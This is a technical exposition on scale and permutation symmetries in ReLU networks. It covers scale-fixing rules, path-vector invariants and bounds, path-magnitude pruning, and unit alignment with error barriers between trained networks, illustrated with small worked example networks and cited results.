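The unit-norm procedure can fail to remove the second free scale of a unit with batch normalisation, because Pittorino and colleagues multiply the outgoing weights by the incoming norm n here too. The batch-normalised unit from the earlier example computes the same function as its copy with incoming weights ten times as long and matching statistics, and both have outgoing weight 1. Their incoming norms are 5 and 50, so the procedure changes their outgoing weights to 5 and 50. This moves the meaningless length of the incoming weights into the outgoing weight, which adds 45 to the distance between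 the two units.

This problem disappears if the batch-norm layer is first merged into the weights, because both copies then have weights (0.6, 0.8), bias −0.1 and outgoing weight 2. Merging uses the stored statistics, so the result describes the network at inference. The code that Gonon and colleagues use to rescale such units also preserves the function at inference but not in training mode, because it multiplies the stored mean and the shift by the unit's factor and leaves the variance and the gain unchanged.

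With skip connections, several layers write to the same channel and must share one factor, so the unit-norm rule can't give all of them norm 1. None of the three architectures that Pittorino and colleagues tested has skip connections. One workable rule is to take the factor from the first layer that writes to the channel. If that layer's weights for the channel have norm 3 and a later block's have norm 4, the rule gives the first layer's weights norm 1, but the later block's need not end up with norm 1. Using the joint norm of all the layers is circular, though it seems fairer, because the size of the later weights depends on the factors inside their block, which depend in turn on the shared factor.

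The smallest-norm rule extends more easily to tied channels. A shared factor balances all the weights that enter the tied channels against all those that leave them. Tying factors makes some of the variables t_j equal, and the sum of exponentials still has a single minimum. For factors shared between residual blocks, Stock and colleagues use an approximate formula inspired by electrical circuits. It preserves the network's function, as any positive factors would, but their proof that the result is unique doesn't cover it.

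### Units with no input or no output

Network C does not meet the condition in Stock and colleagues' theorem, because unit 1 has no nonzero outgoing weight. Shrinking the unit's incoming weights always lowers the total norm, so no rescaled copy has the smallest norm. The natural convention is to take the limit and set all the unit's weights to zero, which gives a distance of √10, about 3.16, between C and A. Code that applies the formula directly multiplies the incoming weights by √(0/5) = 0 and then divides 0 by 0.

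The unit-norm rule can be applied to C, but it gives unit 1's incoming weights norm 1 even though they have no effect on the output. If another network matches C except that unit 1's incoming weights are (4, −3), the two compute the same function but are 1.41 apart after unit-norm scaling. Under the smallest-norm convention, their distance is 0.

A unit whose incoming weights are all zero outputs a constant, which is zero if its bias is zero or negative. Kutomanov's procedure leaves such a unit unscaled to avoid dividing by zero, but this doesn't fix its scale. For example, the procedure treats bias 2 with outgoing weight 3 as different from bias 4 with outgoing weight 1.5, although the two are equivalent. The smallest-norm rule does worse if it ignores biases, because it can shrink the outgoing weights towards zero while the bias grows without limit. Including the bias in the norm fixes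 both problems when the bias is not zero.

Removing these units before fixing any scales is simpler. This involves adding a constant unit's contribution to the biases of the next layer, setting the weights of every useless unit to zero, and repeating both steps, because removing one unit can leave another without inputs or outputs. Pruned networks are especially likely to need this.

Nearly useless units can't be removed without changing the function, and the two rules treat them very differently. Suppose unit 1 has an outgoing weight of 0.001 in two networks, and its incoming weights are (3, 4) in one and (4, −3) in the other. After rescaling, the two versions of the unit are 1.41 apart under the unit-norm rule but only 0.1 apart under the smallest-norm rule. Tiny incoming weights cause the same problem for the unit-norm rule, because dividing by their norm magnifies the noise that determined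 their direction.

### Fixing scales during training

Scales can also be controlled during training. In one experiment, Van Laarhoven used a strict version of the unit-norm rule, resetting batch-normalised weights to length 1 after every update. Stock and colleagues apply one balancing cycle after every gradient step. Because rescaling also changes the gradients, they correct the stored momentum to match.

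On ImageNet, balancing an 18-layer residual network helped most at small batch sizes. With batches of 32, the balanced network reached a test accuracy of 69.7 per cent, compared with 68.0 for batch normalisation and 66.2 for a baseline without either method. The balanced network and the baseline each kept one batch-norm layer at the end. With batches of 256, batch normalisation was slightly better, at 71.4 per cent compared with 71.1. Balancing a 50-layer network gave unsatisfactory results.

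The smallest-norm copy was not always the best one to train from. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 87.0 per cent accuracy when rebalanced to that copy, compared with 88.9 per cent for the baseline and 89.3 per cent for a weighted version that made the later layers larger. Lebeurrier and colleagues show that the smallest-norm copy also has the smallest gradient and the lowest curvature on toy networks, but these criteria pick different copies on larger networks, so no single copy is the obvious choice.

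Terin uses a gentler method, called soft gauge fixing. In physics, gauge fixing means choosing one description among several that represent the same physical state. Terin adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to a strength μ times the average over hidden units of

(log(‖w‖ + ε) − log(‖v‖ + ε))²,

where w and v are a unit's incoming and outgoing weights and ε prevents the logarithm of zero. The penalty is zero when every unit is balanced. With ε = 0, the average is 1.5 for network A and 19.6 for network B.

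Terin's description of the penalty as acting only on the redundant scales is exact only for balanced units. When a unit's incoming and outgoing norms differ, the gradient changes them by different amounts, so their product, which affects the function, also changes. For unit 1 of A, with incoming norm 5 and outgoing norm 1, the penalty lengthens the outgoing weight five times as fast as it shortens the incoming ones, so the unit's contribution grows. Terin notes that this effect, which is included in the appendix equations, is small near balance.

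Terin trained the 20-unit network on a noisy curve. The validation error was 0.5156 with a weak penalty (μ = 0.05) and 0.5169 without one, a difference well within the variation between runs. At μ = 0.5 the error rose to 0.63. The penalty's main benefit was stability. At a learning rate of 0.02, Terin classed ordinary training as unstable and training with μ = 0.2 as stable, although the unstable runs had the lower error (0.521 against 0.568).

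Neither method replaces fixing scales after training, because a soft penalty leaves some imbalance and both methods change which function the network learns. Anyone comparing two existing models should rescale copies of them, which leaves their functions unchanged.

### Choosing and reporting a rule

Either rule can show whether two files are rescaled copies of one network, but the unit-norm rule takes less computation because it needs only one pass. The units must also be in the same order, which requires a separate matching step. The unit-norm form suits that step and any other question about the directions of single units. For a single distance over a whole network, the smallest-norm form is usually the better default, because weak units count for little and no layer dominates through its width. The distance still depends on the choice of rule, so any ranking of models should be computed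 under both. A ranking that changes between them, as it does for C and D, shouldn't be used to support a conclusion.

A reported distance can't be reproduced without the following details:

- the rule, the norm it uses and any weighting of layers;
- whether the norm includes the biases, and whether the distance does;
- whether the output layer was rescaled, which limits the comparison to predicted classes;
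- how batch-norm layers and tied channels were handled;
- how many units were removed as useless.

It also helps to run each network on the same inputs before and after scale fixing, as Stock and colleagues did with their 18-layer network. If scale fixing leaves the output layer unchanged, the outputs should agree up to rounding error. A larger gap usually means that the rescaling left out a bias, a stored mean or a shared factor.

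## Which quantities stay the same under rescaling?

The distance between two standard copies depends on the rule that produced them. Another approach is to compare invariants, quantities that no rescaling can change. Examples are the rank of a weight matrix and, in a network with one hidden layer, a unit's strength, which is the product of its incoming and outgoing norms. These describe only part of a network. The path vector Φ(θ), which lists the product of the weights along each path from input to output, keeps almost everything about the weights that affects the function.

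### Products along a path

In a layered network, a path starts at an input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at an output. The path vector has one entry for each path, equal to the product of the weights along it. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) also includes paths that start at a bias, whose entries are the bias times all the weights that follow it. For example, a hidden unit with incoming weights (3, 4), bias 10 and one outgoing weight of 2, to the output, contributes the entries 6 and 8 for its inputs and 20 for its bias.

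Rescaling multiplies the weight from unit i to unit j by λ_j/λ_i. Along a path through hidden units j and k, these factors multiply to

(λ_j/1) · (λ_k/λ_j) · (1/λ_k) = 1.

Each λ multiplies one weight on the path and divides the next, so the product of the weights stays the same on a path of any length. On a path that starts at the bias of unit j, rescaling multiplies the bias by λ_j and divides the next weight by λ_j, so the product is also unchanged.

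Here are the path vectors of networks A, B and C, and of D, which is A with unit 1's outgoing weight raised to 3:

| Path | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → unit 1 → output | 3 × 1 = 3 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| x₂ → unit 1 → output | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| x₁ → unit 2 → output | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ → unit 2 → output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output follows from the path vector once it is known which units are switched on. Let a_p(x) be 1 if every hidden unit on path p has a positive output at input x, and 0 otherwise. Then

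f(x) = Σ_p a_p(x) · Φ_p · x_p,

where x_p is the input value at which the path starts, or 1 if it starts at a bias. At (1, 1), both hidden units of A are on, and the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 9. At (1, −1), unit 1 is off, and the two paths through unit 2 give 2·1 + 0·(−1) = 2. Rescaling multiplies a unit's weighted sum by a positive number, which never switches the unit on or off, so the activation pattern a_p(x) is also an invariant.

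The path vector alone does not determine the function, because the activation pattern depends on the signs of the weights. Let network E be network A with all of unit 2's weights negated, so that its incoming weights are (−1, 0) and its outgoing weight is −2. The two minus signs cancel in every product, so E has the same path vector as A. But unit 2 of E is active only when x₁ is negative, so E outputs 7 at (1, 1), where A outputs 9.

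Stock and Gribonval prove that if every hidden unit of a network has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, any other network with the same path vector and the same weight signs is rescaling-equivalent to it. Proofs about when a network's function determines its weights build on this result.

Network C does not meet the condition, since all of unit 1's outgoing weights are zero. The network's path vector is (0, 0, 2, 0) whatever unit 1's incoming weights are, so unit 1 needs no special convention.

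An invariant can't show which layer somebody edited. In the chain of two hidden units with weights 4, 3 and 2, the path product is 24. Raising the first weight to 5 gives 30, but so does raising the second weight to 3.75. The two edited chains are rescaling-equivalent, so every invariant has the same value on both.

### From path distance to outputs

The path distance between two networks is the sum of the absolute differences between their path vectors, ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁. From A, it is 0 to B, 7 to C and 14 to D. The main theorem of Gonon and colleagues relates it to the outputs. If no weight has opposite signs in the two networks, then for every input x

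‖f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁,

where ‖x‖∞ is the largest entry of x in absolute value. For A and C at (1, 1), the right side is 1 × 7 and the outputs differ by 9 − 2 = 7, so the bound is exact. It is exact for A and D as well, whose outputs are 9 and 23. For A and C, the bound based on raw weights was 168. A path distance can therefore be read directly as a limit on the change in output.

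The bound covers the worst case, so it can be loose at a particular input. At (1, −1), A and C both output 2, but the bound is still 7. At (0.1, 0.1), their outputs differ by 0.7, but the bound is again 7, this time because of the 1 in the maximum. The 1 is needed because contributions from paths that start at a bias don't shrink with the input. Gonon and colleagues prove a sharper version that multiplies only the differences on input paths by ‖x‖∞ and adds the differences on bias paths separately. A and C have no biases, so the sharper bound at (0.1, 0.1) is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, which is again exact.

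The proof moves gradually from one network to the other. Weight i follows the curve

θ_i(t) = sign(θ_i) · |θ_i|^(1−t) · |θ′_i|^t,

from t = 0 to t = 1. No weight changes sign on the way, and every path product moves in one direction only, from its old value to its new one. For a given input, units switch on or off at only finitely many moments. Between two such moments the activation pattern is constant, so by the output formula the output changes by at most max(‖x‖∞, 1) times the change in the path vector. Because each product moves in one direction, the changes over all the stretches add up to exactly the path distance. Weights that are zero in one of the networks follow by taking a limit.

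### When weights change sign

A and E show why the theorem needs its condition on signs. Their path distance is 0, but their outputs at (1, 1) differ by 2. Any gradual change from A to E takes unit 2's weights through zero, so the product has to fall from 2 to 0 and rise back to 2. The path distance does not measure this change because it compares only the two endpoints.

Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, always satisfies the condition. So does rounding weights to fewer digits, since rounding never moves a weight past zero. A small enough gradient step also satisfies it, provided no weight is exactly zero. Fine-tuning may not, because a large model usually has some weights so close to zero that slight training changes their sign.

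When some weights have opposite signs in the two networks, Gonon and colleagues introduce a third network, a copy of the second with those weights set to zero. No weight changes sign between this network and either of the others, so the two bounds can be added to bound the difference between the original networks. For A and E, the third network has both of unit 2's nonzero weights set to zero. Its path distance to each of A and E is 2, for a total of 4, and the true difference of 2 is below that.

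The same technique gives a bound in terms of the raw weights that holds whatever their signs. For A and C, the new bound is 112, compared with 168 for the older one, but rescaling the networks still increases the new bound.

For two independently trained networks, the bound obtained through a third network is not very informative. If their signs are unrelated, about half of the weights have opposite signs, and a path through ten weights is nonzero in the intermediate network only if all ten signs agree, which happens for about one path in a thousand. The intermediate path vector is then almost zero, and the bound is close to the sum of the two networks' path norms, where the path norm ‖Φ(θ)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the path vector's entries. Two networks with nothing in common would get almost the same bound. The theorem is therefore most useful for comparing a model with its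 modified copy, since their weights mostly have the same signs.

### Adding up 10⁵³ paths

A deep network has far too many paths to list. Lebeurrier and colleagues counted them for several networks, taking a CIFAR-10 image as input:

| Network | Parameters | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 500 | 2.0 million | 3.8 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-18 (a residual network with 18 layers) | 11.7 million | 2.2 × 10⁵³ |
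| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2.6 × 10¹³⁶ |

They obtained these counts without listing any paths. When every weight is 1, every path product is 1, so a network given an input of all ones outputs its number of paths. For network A this gives 2 + 2 = 4.

The path norm can be computed similarly, by replacing every weight and bias with its absolute value, feeding in an input of all ones, and adding up the outputs. Every weighted sum is then zero or positive, so the ReLUs leave it unchanged, and each layer adds up the contributions of all the paths that reach it. For network A, the result is 1·(3 + 4) + 2·(1 + 0) = 9, which matches the sum over its individual paths, 3 + 4 + 2 + 0. For network B, it is also 9, from 0.1 × 70 + 2.

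*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends this to networks with skip connections, biases and pooling. Skip connections add paths through the network, and batch normalisation counts as an ordinary linear layer, as it is at inference. Max-pooling passes on only its largest input, which would leave out the paths through the others, so the method replaces each maximum with a sum before the forward pass. For a ResNet-18, the computation took 15 milliseconds on one GPU.

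The path distance has no such general shortcut. It is always at least the difference between the two path norms, so two forward passes give a lower bound. The bound is exact if the same network has the larger or equal product in absolute value on every path, and the two networks' products never have opposite signs. Gonon and colleagues omit the sign condition from their lemma, but it is necessary because products of 3 and −2 differ by 5, while their absolute values differ by only 1. Pruning meets both conditions. For example, A and C have path norms of 9 and 2, and their path distance is 7. Rounding meets them if it always goes towards zero or always away from it.

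When a model is fine-tuned, some path products grow and others shrink, so the changes partly cancel in the difference of norms. The true path distance lies between that difference and the looser upper limit that Gonon and colleagues derive from unit-norm copies. Listing the paths is feasible in a network with one hidden layer. For example, 784 inputs, 500 hidden units and 10 outputs give about 3.9 million products.

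The path norm also limits how much a network's outputs can change when its input changes. If no entry of the input changes by more than δ, the outputs change by at most δ times the path norm. For network A with δ = 0.1 the limit is 0.9, and changing the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) reaches it.

An older limit of the same kind multiplies together the largest row sum from each layer, where a row sum is the total of the absolute weights entering one unit. This gives 7 × 3 = 21 for A and 70 × 2.1 = 147 for B, although they compute the same function. Gonon and colleagues prove that the path norm is never larger than this product and equals it after a suitable rescaling. For A, this rescaling divides each hidden unit's incoming weights by their row sum, which leaves row sums of 1 in the hidden layer and 7 + 2 = 9 at the output.

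In large networks, however, the path norm is very large because it counts every path as if all units were on at once and no positive product offset a negative one. Gonon and colleagues used it to bound the error of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and the bound was about 30 orders of magnitude larger than the error gap they observed. Pruning the network reduced the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude. Bounds on output differences add up paths in the same way, so for deep networks the theorem is better suited to ranking possible changes than to predicting the size of their effects.

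### Pruning by path instead of by size

Invariant quantities are useful for pruning, which requires ranking a network's weights. The standard method ranks them by absolute value, which changes under rescaling. Gonon and colleagues instead rank them by path magnitude, which stays the same. To get a weight's path magnitude, they multiply the weights along each path through it and add up the absolute values of these products. The result equals the drop in the path norm when the weight is set to zero.

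| Weight | Size in A | Size in B | Path magnitude in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, from x₁ | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Unit 1, from x₂ | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Unit 1, outgoing | 1 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Unit 2, from x₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit 2, from x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2, outgoing | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In B, the smallest nonzero weight is unit 1's outgoing weight. Pruning by size removes this weight first, which turns B's function into C's. Pruning by path magnitude removes it last.

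One backward pass gives the path magnitude of every weight, which is the weight times the derivative of the path norm with respect to it. For unit 1's outgoing weight, this is 1 × 7 in A and 0.1 × 70 in B, so it equals 7 in both. The computation took 32 milliseconds for a ResNet-18, compared with 3 for sorting the weights by size. Removing weights changes the output by at most their total path magnitude times max(‖x‖∞, 1).

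A third criterion, Optimal Brain Damage, estimates how much the training loss would rise if each weight were removed. Gonon and colleagues prove that rescaling does not change the exact score. In practice, the score relies on a random estimate of the loss's curvature, which rescaling does change.

They tested the method on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. After training, they removed a fixed share of the weights, reset the remaining ones to their values after epoch 5 and trained for another 85 epochs. In some runs they first rescaled the trained network at random. Between the two convolutions of a residual block, they multiplied each channel's incoming weights by 1, 128 or 4,096, divided its outgoing weights by the same number, and adjusted the batch-norm layer so that the function stayed the same. The test accuracies in per cent, against 67.7 for the unpruned network, were:

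| Share of weights removed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By path magnitude, rescaled or not | 68.6 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 |
| By size, not rescaled | 69.0 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| By size, rescaled | 68.8 | 68.7 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 15.8 |

Gonon and colleagues describe the two methods as equally accurate without rescaling, though pruning by size was ahead by 0.2 to 0.5 points at every pruning level. After rescaling, pruning by size did much worse once it removed 40 per cent or more of the weights.

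Because the weights were reset to epoch 5, the rescaled weights were not used in the second round of training, and the whole loss of accuracy came from the choice of which weights to remove. Dividing a channel's outgoing weights by 4,096 makes them among the smallest in the network, so pruning by size probably cut many useful channels off from the next layer. The rescaling was deliberate, and ordinary training does not produce factors this extreme, so most users of size-based pruning would not meet this problem.

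### A smaller set of paths

The path vector is long because its entries are not independent. Take a hidden unit with incoming weights w₁ and w₂ and outgoing weights w₃ and w₄. It has four paths, but three of them determine the fourth:

w₂w₄ = (w₁w₄)(w₂w₃)/(w₁w₃).

Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) prove in *G-SGD* that a network with m weights and H hidden units has m − H independent paths, called basis paths. The reduction by H matches the number of free scales, one per hidden unit. For a ResNet-18, this would mean about 11.7 million path values instead of 10⁵³. If no weight is zero, the values of the basis paths and the signs of H selected weights together determine a network up to rescaling.

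Meng and colleagues trained networks by applying each gradient step to the values of the basis paths and then converting the result back into weights, which takes little extra computation. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the test error of a 34-layer network without skip connections from 36.4 to 30.7 per cent. For a residual network of the same depth, where they could use the invariance only inside each block, the error fell from 28.6 to 27.7 per cent.

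Basis paths are less suitable for measuring distances, because there are many ways to choose them and a sum of differences over one choice leaves out changes on all the other paths. The theorem of Gonon and colleagues requires the full path vector.

### Rescaling in generalisation bounds

Rescaling can also change guarantees about a network's error on new data. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to networks drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. It limits their average error on new data to their average training error plus a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far Q is from a distribution P chosen before seeing the data. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, point out that rescaling the networks drawn from Q doesn't change the functions they compute, but can make the divergence,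 and so the bound, arbitrarily large.

Measuring the divergence between distributions of path vectors and signs would remove the problem, and they prove that the resulting bound is never worse than the one in raw weights. But they found no practical way to compute it, because the distribution of a product of normally distributed weights has no convenient formula, and paths that share a weight are not independent.

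They therefore look for the rescaling that minimizes the ordinary KL divergence. This avoids the problem with the raw distance between A and C, because rescaling both distributions in the same way leaves the KL divergence unchanged. For the same reason, only one of them needs to be rescaled. If P is a normal distribution centred on zero, there is exactly one best set of factors, and adjusting one unit at a time converges to it.

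Rouchouse and colleagues tried this on fully connected networks trained on MNIST and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The divergence typically became about four times smaller and the bound about two times smaller. Some bounds that had been vacuous, allowing an error rate of 100 per cent or more, fell below that level. Choosing the scale well thus improves these guarantees modestly, at least for networks of up to about 5 million weights.

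### Reordering and attention

Reordering a layer's units also reorders the entries of the path vector. Swapping the two units of network A leaves its function unchanged but gives the path vector (2, 0, 3, 4), at a path distance of 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10 from the original. The path norm stays at 9 because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, but many networks with different functions also have a path norm of 9. Comparing two independently trained networks by path distance therefore requires aligning their units first, as with scale-fixed weights.

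The framework of Gonon and colleagues excludes attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different parts of their input. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a whole transformer, even one that uses ReLU units in its other layers.

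## What do trained networks look like once scale and order are removed?

Scale fixing makes the weights of two networks comparable, but it doesn't determine which unit of one network corresponds to which unit of the other. Network A′ is network A with its two hidden units swapped, which doesn't change the function. In the unit-norm form, A has one unit with incoming weights (0.6, 0.8) and outgoing weight 5, and another with incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 2. A′ has the same units in the opposite order, so the distance between the scale-fixed copies is √(0.8 + 0.8 + 9 + 9), or about 4.4. Network C, which computes a different function, is only slightly further from A, at a distance of 5.

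Independent training runs almost always produce networks with their hidden units in different orders, so comparing the networks requires alignment, which means reordering the hidden units of one to match those of the other.

### Matching the units of one layer

Alignment starts from a similarity matrix, with a row for each unit of the first network and a column for each unit of the second. For unit-norm weights, the obvious measure of similarity is the cosine. Suppose that network F has two hidden units with incoming weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Its similarities with A are:

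| | F, unit 1 | F, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, unit 1 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| A, unit 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Pairing the two most similar units first joins unit 1 with unit 1 and leaves two perpendicular units to form the other pair, for a total similarity of 0.96. Pairing the units crosswise gives 1.6. Finding the pairing with the highest total is called the assignment problem. A layer of H units has H! possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows roughly as H³. With unit-norm weights, the best pairing also gives the smallest distance between the incoming weights, since each pair adds 2 − 2·cosine to the squared distance.

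The scales have to be fixed before units are matched, because the inner product of two raw weight vectors grows with their lengths. Rescaling unit 1 by 10 in both networks changes neither function, but the four inner products of the incoming weights become 96, 8, 8 and 0. The best pairing changes to unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, which totals 96 against 16 for the other pairing.

Researchers can also feed both networks the same inputs and compare the outputs of their hidden units. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) pairs the units so that their outputs are as close as possible. The distance between outputs also depends on scale, since rescaling a unit multiplies its output. Rescaling doesn't change the correlation between two units' outputs, and Ainsworth and colleagues found that matching by correlation worked equally well.

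### Several layers at once

In a deeper network, the order of units in one layer affects the comparison of the next, because each unit in the second hidden layer has one incoming weight for each unit in the first. Pittorino and colleagues handle this in a single pass from input to output. They fix the scales of both networks, match the units of the first hidden layer by their incoming weights, reorder the second network's units along with their outgoing weights, and move on to the next layer.

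Ainsworth and colleagues use the outgoing weights as well. Their method, weight matching, works as follows:

1. Choose a hidden layer and keep the order of all the other layers fixed.
2. For each possible pair of units in that layer, add the inner product of their incoming weights to the inner product of their outgoing weights.
3. Solve the assignment problem for these sums and reorder the layer.
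4. Do the same for the other layers, in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

No step can lower the total similarity, so the procedure always stops, usually within seconds or a few minutes. But it can stop at an ordering that no change to a single layer improves, even though changing two layers together would.

Finding the best ordering of all layers at once is much harder. In a weight matrix between two hidden layers, one layer's order determines the rows and the other's determines the columns, so the best order for each layer depends on the order of the other. With one hidden layer this doesn't arise, and solving a single assignment problem gives the exact answer. With two or more, Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve many problems for which nobody knows a fast method.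 They also prove that no fast method can guarantee a total within a constant factor of the best. A ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 possible orderings, which is too many to try them all.

Matching by activations needs data, but it can compare each layer's outputs independently of the other layers. Ainsworth and colleagues' third method searches for the ordering that gives the average of the two networks the lowest loss. It gave the best results but took far more computation.

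Two networks are easy to align when an exact match exists. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) shuffled the hidden units of a small random network and of two pretrained image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Weight matching restored the original order exactly in every run. Independently trained networks have no exact match, so the quality of an alignment has to be judged by other means.

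### Flat and sharp solutions on a torus

A common test measures the barrier, which is the highest error or loss along a path through weight space from one network to the other. There can be a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Averaging the raw weights of A and A′ gives a network with two identical units, each with incoming weights (2, 2) and outgoing weight 1.5. This network outputs 12 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, −1), while A and A′ both output 9 and 2 at those points.

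Pittorino and colleagues used such paths to study trained networks with and without the two symmetries. They worked with three architectures:

- a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units;
- a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers, of 20 and 50 channels, and a fully connected layer of 500 units;
- VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, with batch normalisation.

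They trained the first two on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 only. For each, they produced three kinds of solution. The standard kind came from stochastic gradient descent with momentum. For flatter solutions, they trained five copies of a network while pulling the copies towards each other. For sharper ones, they started from weights already fitted to randomly labelled images, a method designed to produce networks that generalise badly. Training ran for 300 epochs without weight decay, long enough to bring the training error below 1 per cent.

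To check that the solutions differed in flatness, they changed each weight at random in proportion to its own size and measured the rise in training error. Rescaling does not affect this measure. The three kinds of solution ranked in the expected order of flatness, and the flatter ones had lower test error. This is an easier test than those Andriushchenko and colleagues ran on ordinary models, because one of the three groups was built to generalise badly.

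There are six ways to combine the three kinds, and for each combination Pittorino and colleagues took five pairs of networks. They compared three paths between the networks of each pair:

- the straight line between the raw weights;
- the straight line after alignment, with the scales left as training had set them;
- the shortest path between the aligned and scale-fixed networks.

The third path is curved. In the unit-norm form, each hidden unit's incoming weights lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the spheres together form a higher-dimensional relative of the torus, hence the title *Deep Networks on Toroids*. A straight line between two points on a sphere cuts through its inside. For example, the midpoint of the straight line from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0) is (0.8, 0.4), which has length 0.89, while the midpoint of the shortest path along the sphere is (0.89, 0.45), which has length 1.

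Reordering the neurons lowered the error barriers between networks the most. Fixing the scales had little effect on the height of the barriers, as Pittorino and colleagues expected, because it doesn't alter the training error of the two networks at the ends of the path. But it changed the distances between networks and the shape of the error curves. Between a flat and a sharp solution, the curve rose more gently on the flat side, as it should. With both symmetries removed, the barriers were consistently lowest between two flat solutions, higher between two standard ones, and highest between two sharp ones.

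Once the networks' scale was fixed and they were aligned, flatter solutions were consistently closer to each other than sharper ones were. Pittorino and colleagues take this as support for the view that flat solutions lie at the centre of a connected region and sharper ones branch out from it. The evidence is thin, with five pairs per combination. For VGG16, the distances also include the arbitrary scale that their procedure leaves in batch-normalised networks.

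An error barrier sometimes remained after the symmetries were removed. Even between flat VGG16 solutions, the training error on the direct path still reached around 20 per cent. Pittorino and colleagues then built paths with one bend by aligning the two networks, training their midpoint for another 300 epochs, and joining the result to each network along the sphere. On these paths, the error of VGG16 stayed below 0.1 per cent for every combination of solutions.

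They also tested networks whose weights and activations can only be 1 or −1. These networks have no free scale, though flipping the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights still preserves the function. Removing order and sign lowered the barriers between deep binary networks, but large barriers remained, especially for a convolutional architecture. Arbitrary scale can't explain the remaining barriers, at least in these networks.

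### Why averaged networks lose their signal

The interest in straight paths comes from a 2021 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that, for wide enough networks, nearly all solutions found by stochastic gradient descent can have their neurons reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between them. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) summarises the evidence of the time. After alignment, barriers shrank as networks became wider, almost to zero for very wide fully connected networks on MNIST, but rose sharply with depth. In 2020, Singh and Jaggi aligned pairs of ResNet-18 networks that were over 93 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on the path between them still fell to 77 per cent.

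Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to connect independently trained residual networks with no barrier. Their networks were wide, and Jordan and colleagues point out that they used layer normalisation instead of the usual batch normalisation. A barrier remained on ImageNet. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. This does not refute the conjecture, because gradient descent did not produce the pair, but it means that any general absence of barriers must depend on the training method and not only on the architecture.

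Jordan and colleagues explained much of the remaining barrier. Take a unit in the first hidden layer of the averaged network. Its weighted sum is the average of the sums X₁ and X₂ of the two matched units. If X₁ and X₂ have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, then

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (1 + ρ)/2 · Var(X₁).

With perfect matches, ρ is 1 and no variance is lost. In practice, the typical correlation between aligned units was only about 0.4, which means averaging them loses 30 per cent of the variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but if every layer lost the same share, less than 3 per cent of the variance would remain after ten layers. In an averaged fully connected network with 35 layers, the variance fell almost to zero by the last layer. In averaged VGG and ResNet-50 networks, it fell more than tenfold. The last layers then give nearly the same output for every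 input, so the network can no longer distinguish between inputs.

This variance collapse is a loss of scale caused by averaging, not by the freedom to rescale. Averaging two vectors of equal length that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, so the collapse occurs even when both networks have identical scales. The average of two unit-norm vectors with cosine c has squared length (1 + c)/2, the same expression as above. A path along the sphere keeps the length at 1, which counteracts part of the collapse, but it doesn't account for the biases or the data.

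Jordan and colleagues propose a correction to the averaged network. They run both original networks on training data and record the mean and standard deviation of each unit's weighted sum. In the averaged network, they then multiply the matching unit's weighted sum by a factor and add a constant, so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those recorded in the two originals. They don't compensate in the next layer, so the correction, unlike a rescaling, changes the function the network computes.

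| Networks | Barrier after alignment | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 16 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 76 per cent | 20 per cent |

A high barrier after alignment is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned different things. Much of the barrier can come from averaging their weights, and the networks can be compared without averaging them.

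### Where alignment still fails

Later studies show that the success of alignment depends on the method, the architecture and the number of networks. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, trained pairs of VGG16 networks with layer normalisation on CIFAR-10. Without alignment, the error barrier was about 70 per cent. They computed one reordering of the units from the finished networks and applied it to earlier checkpoints of the same two runs. The barrier between matching checkpoints was 3 to 8 per cent throughout training, so the correspondence between the units seems to form early.

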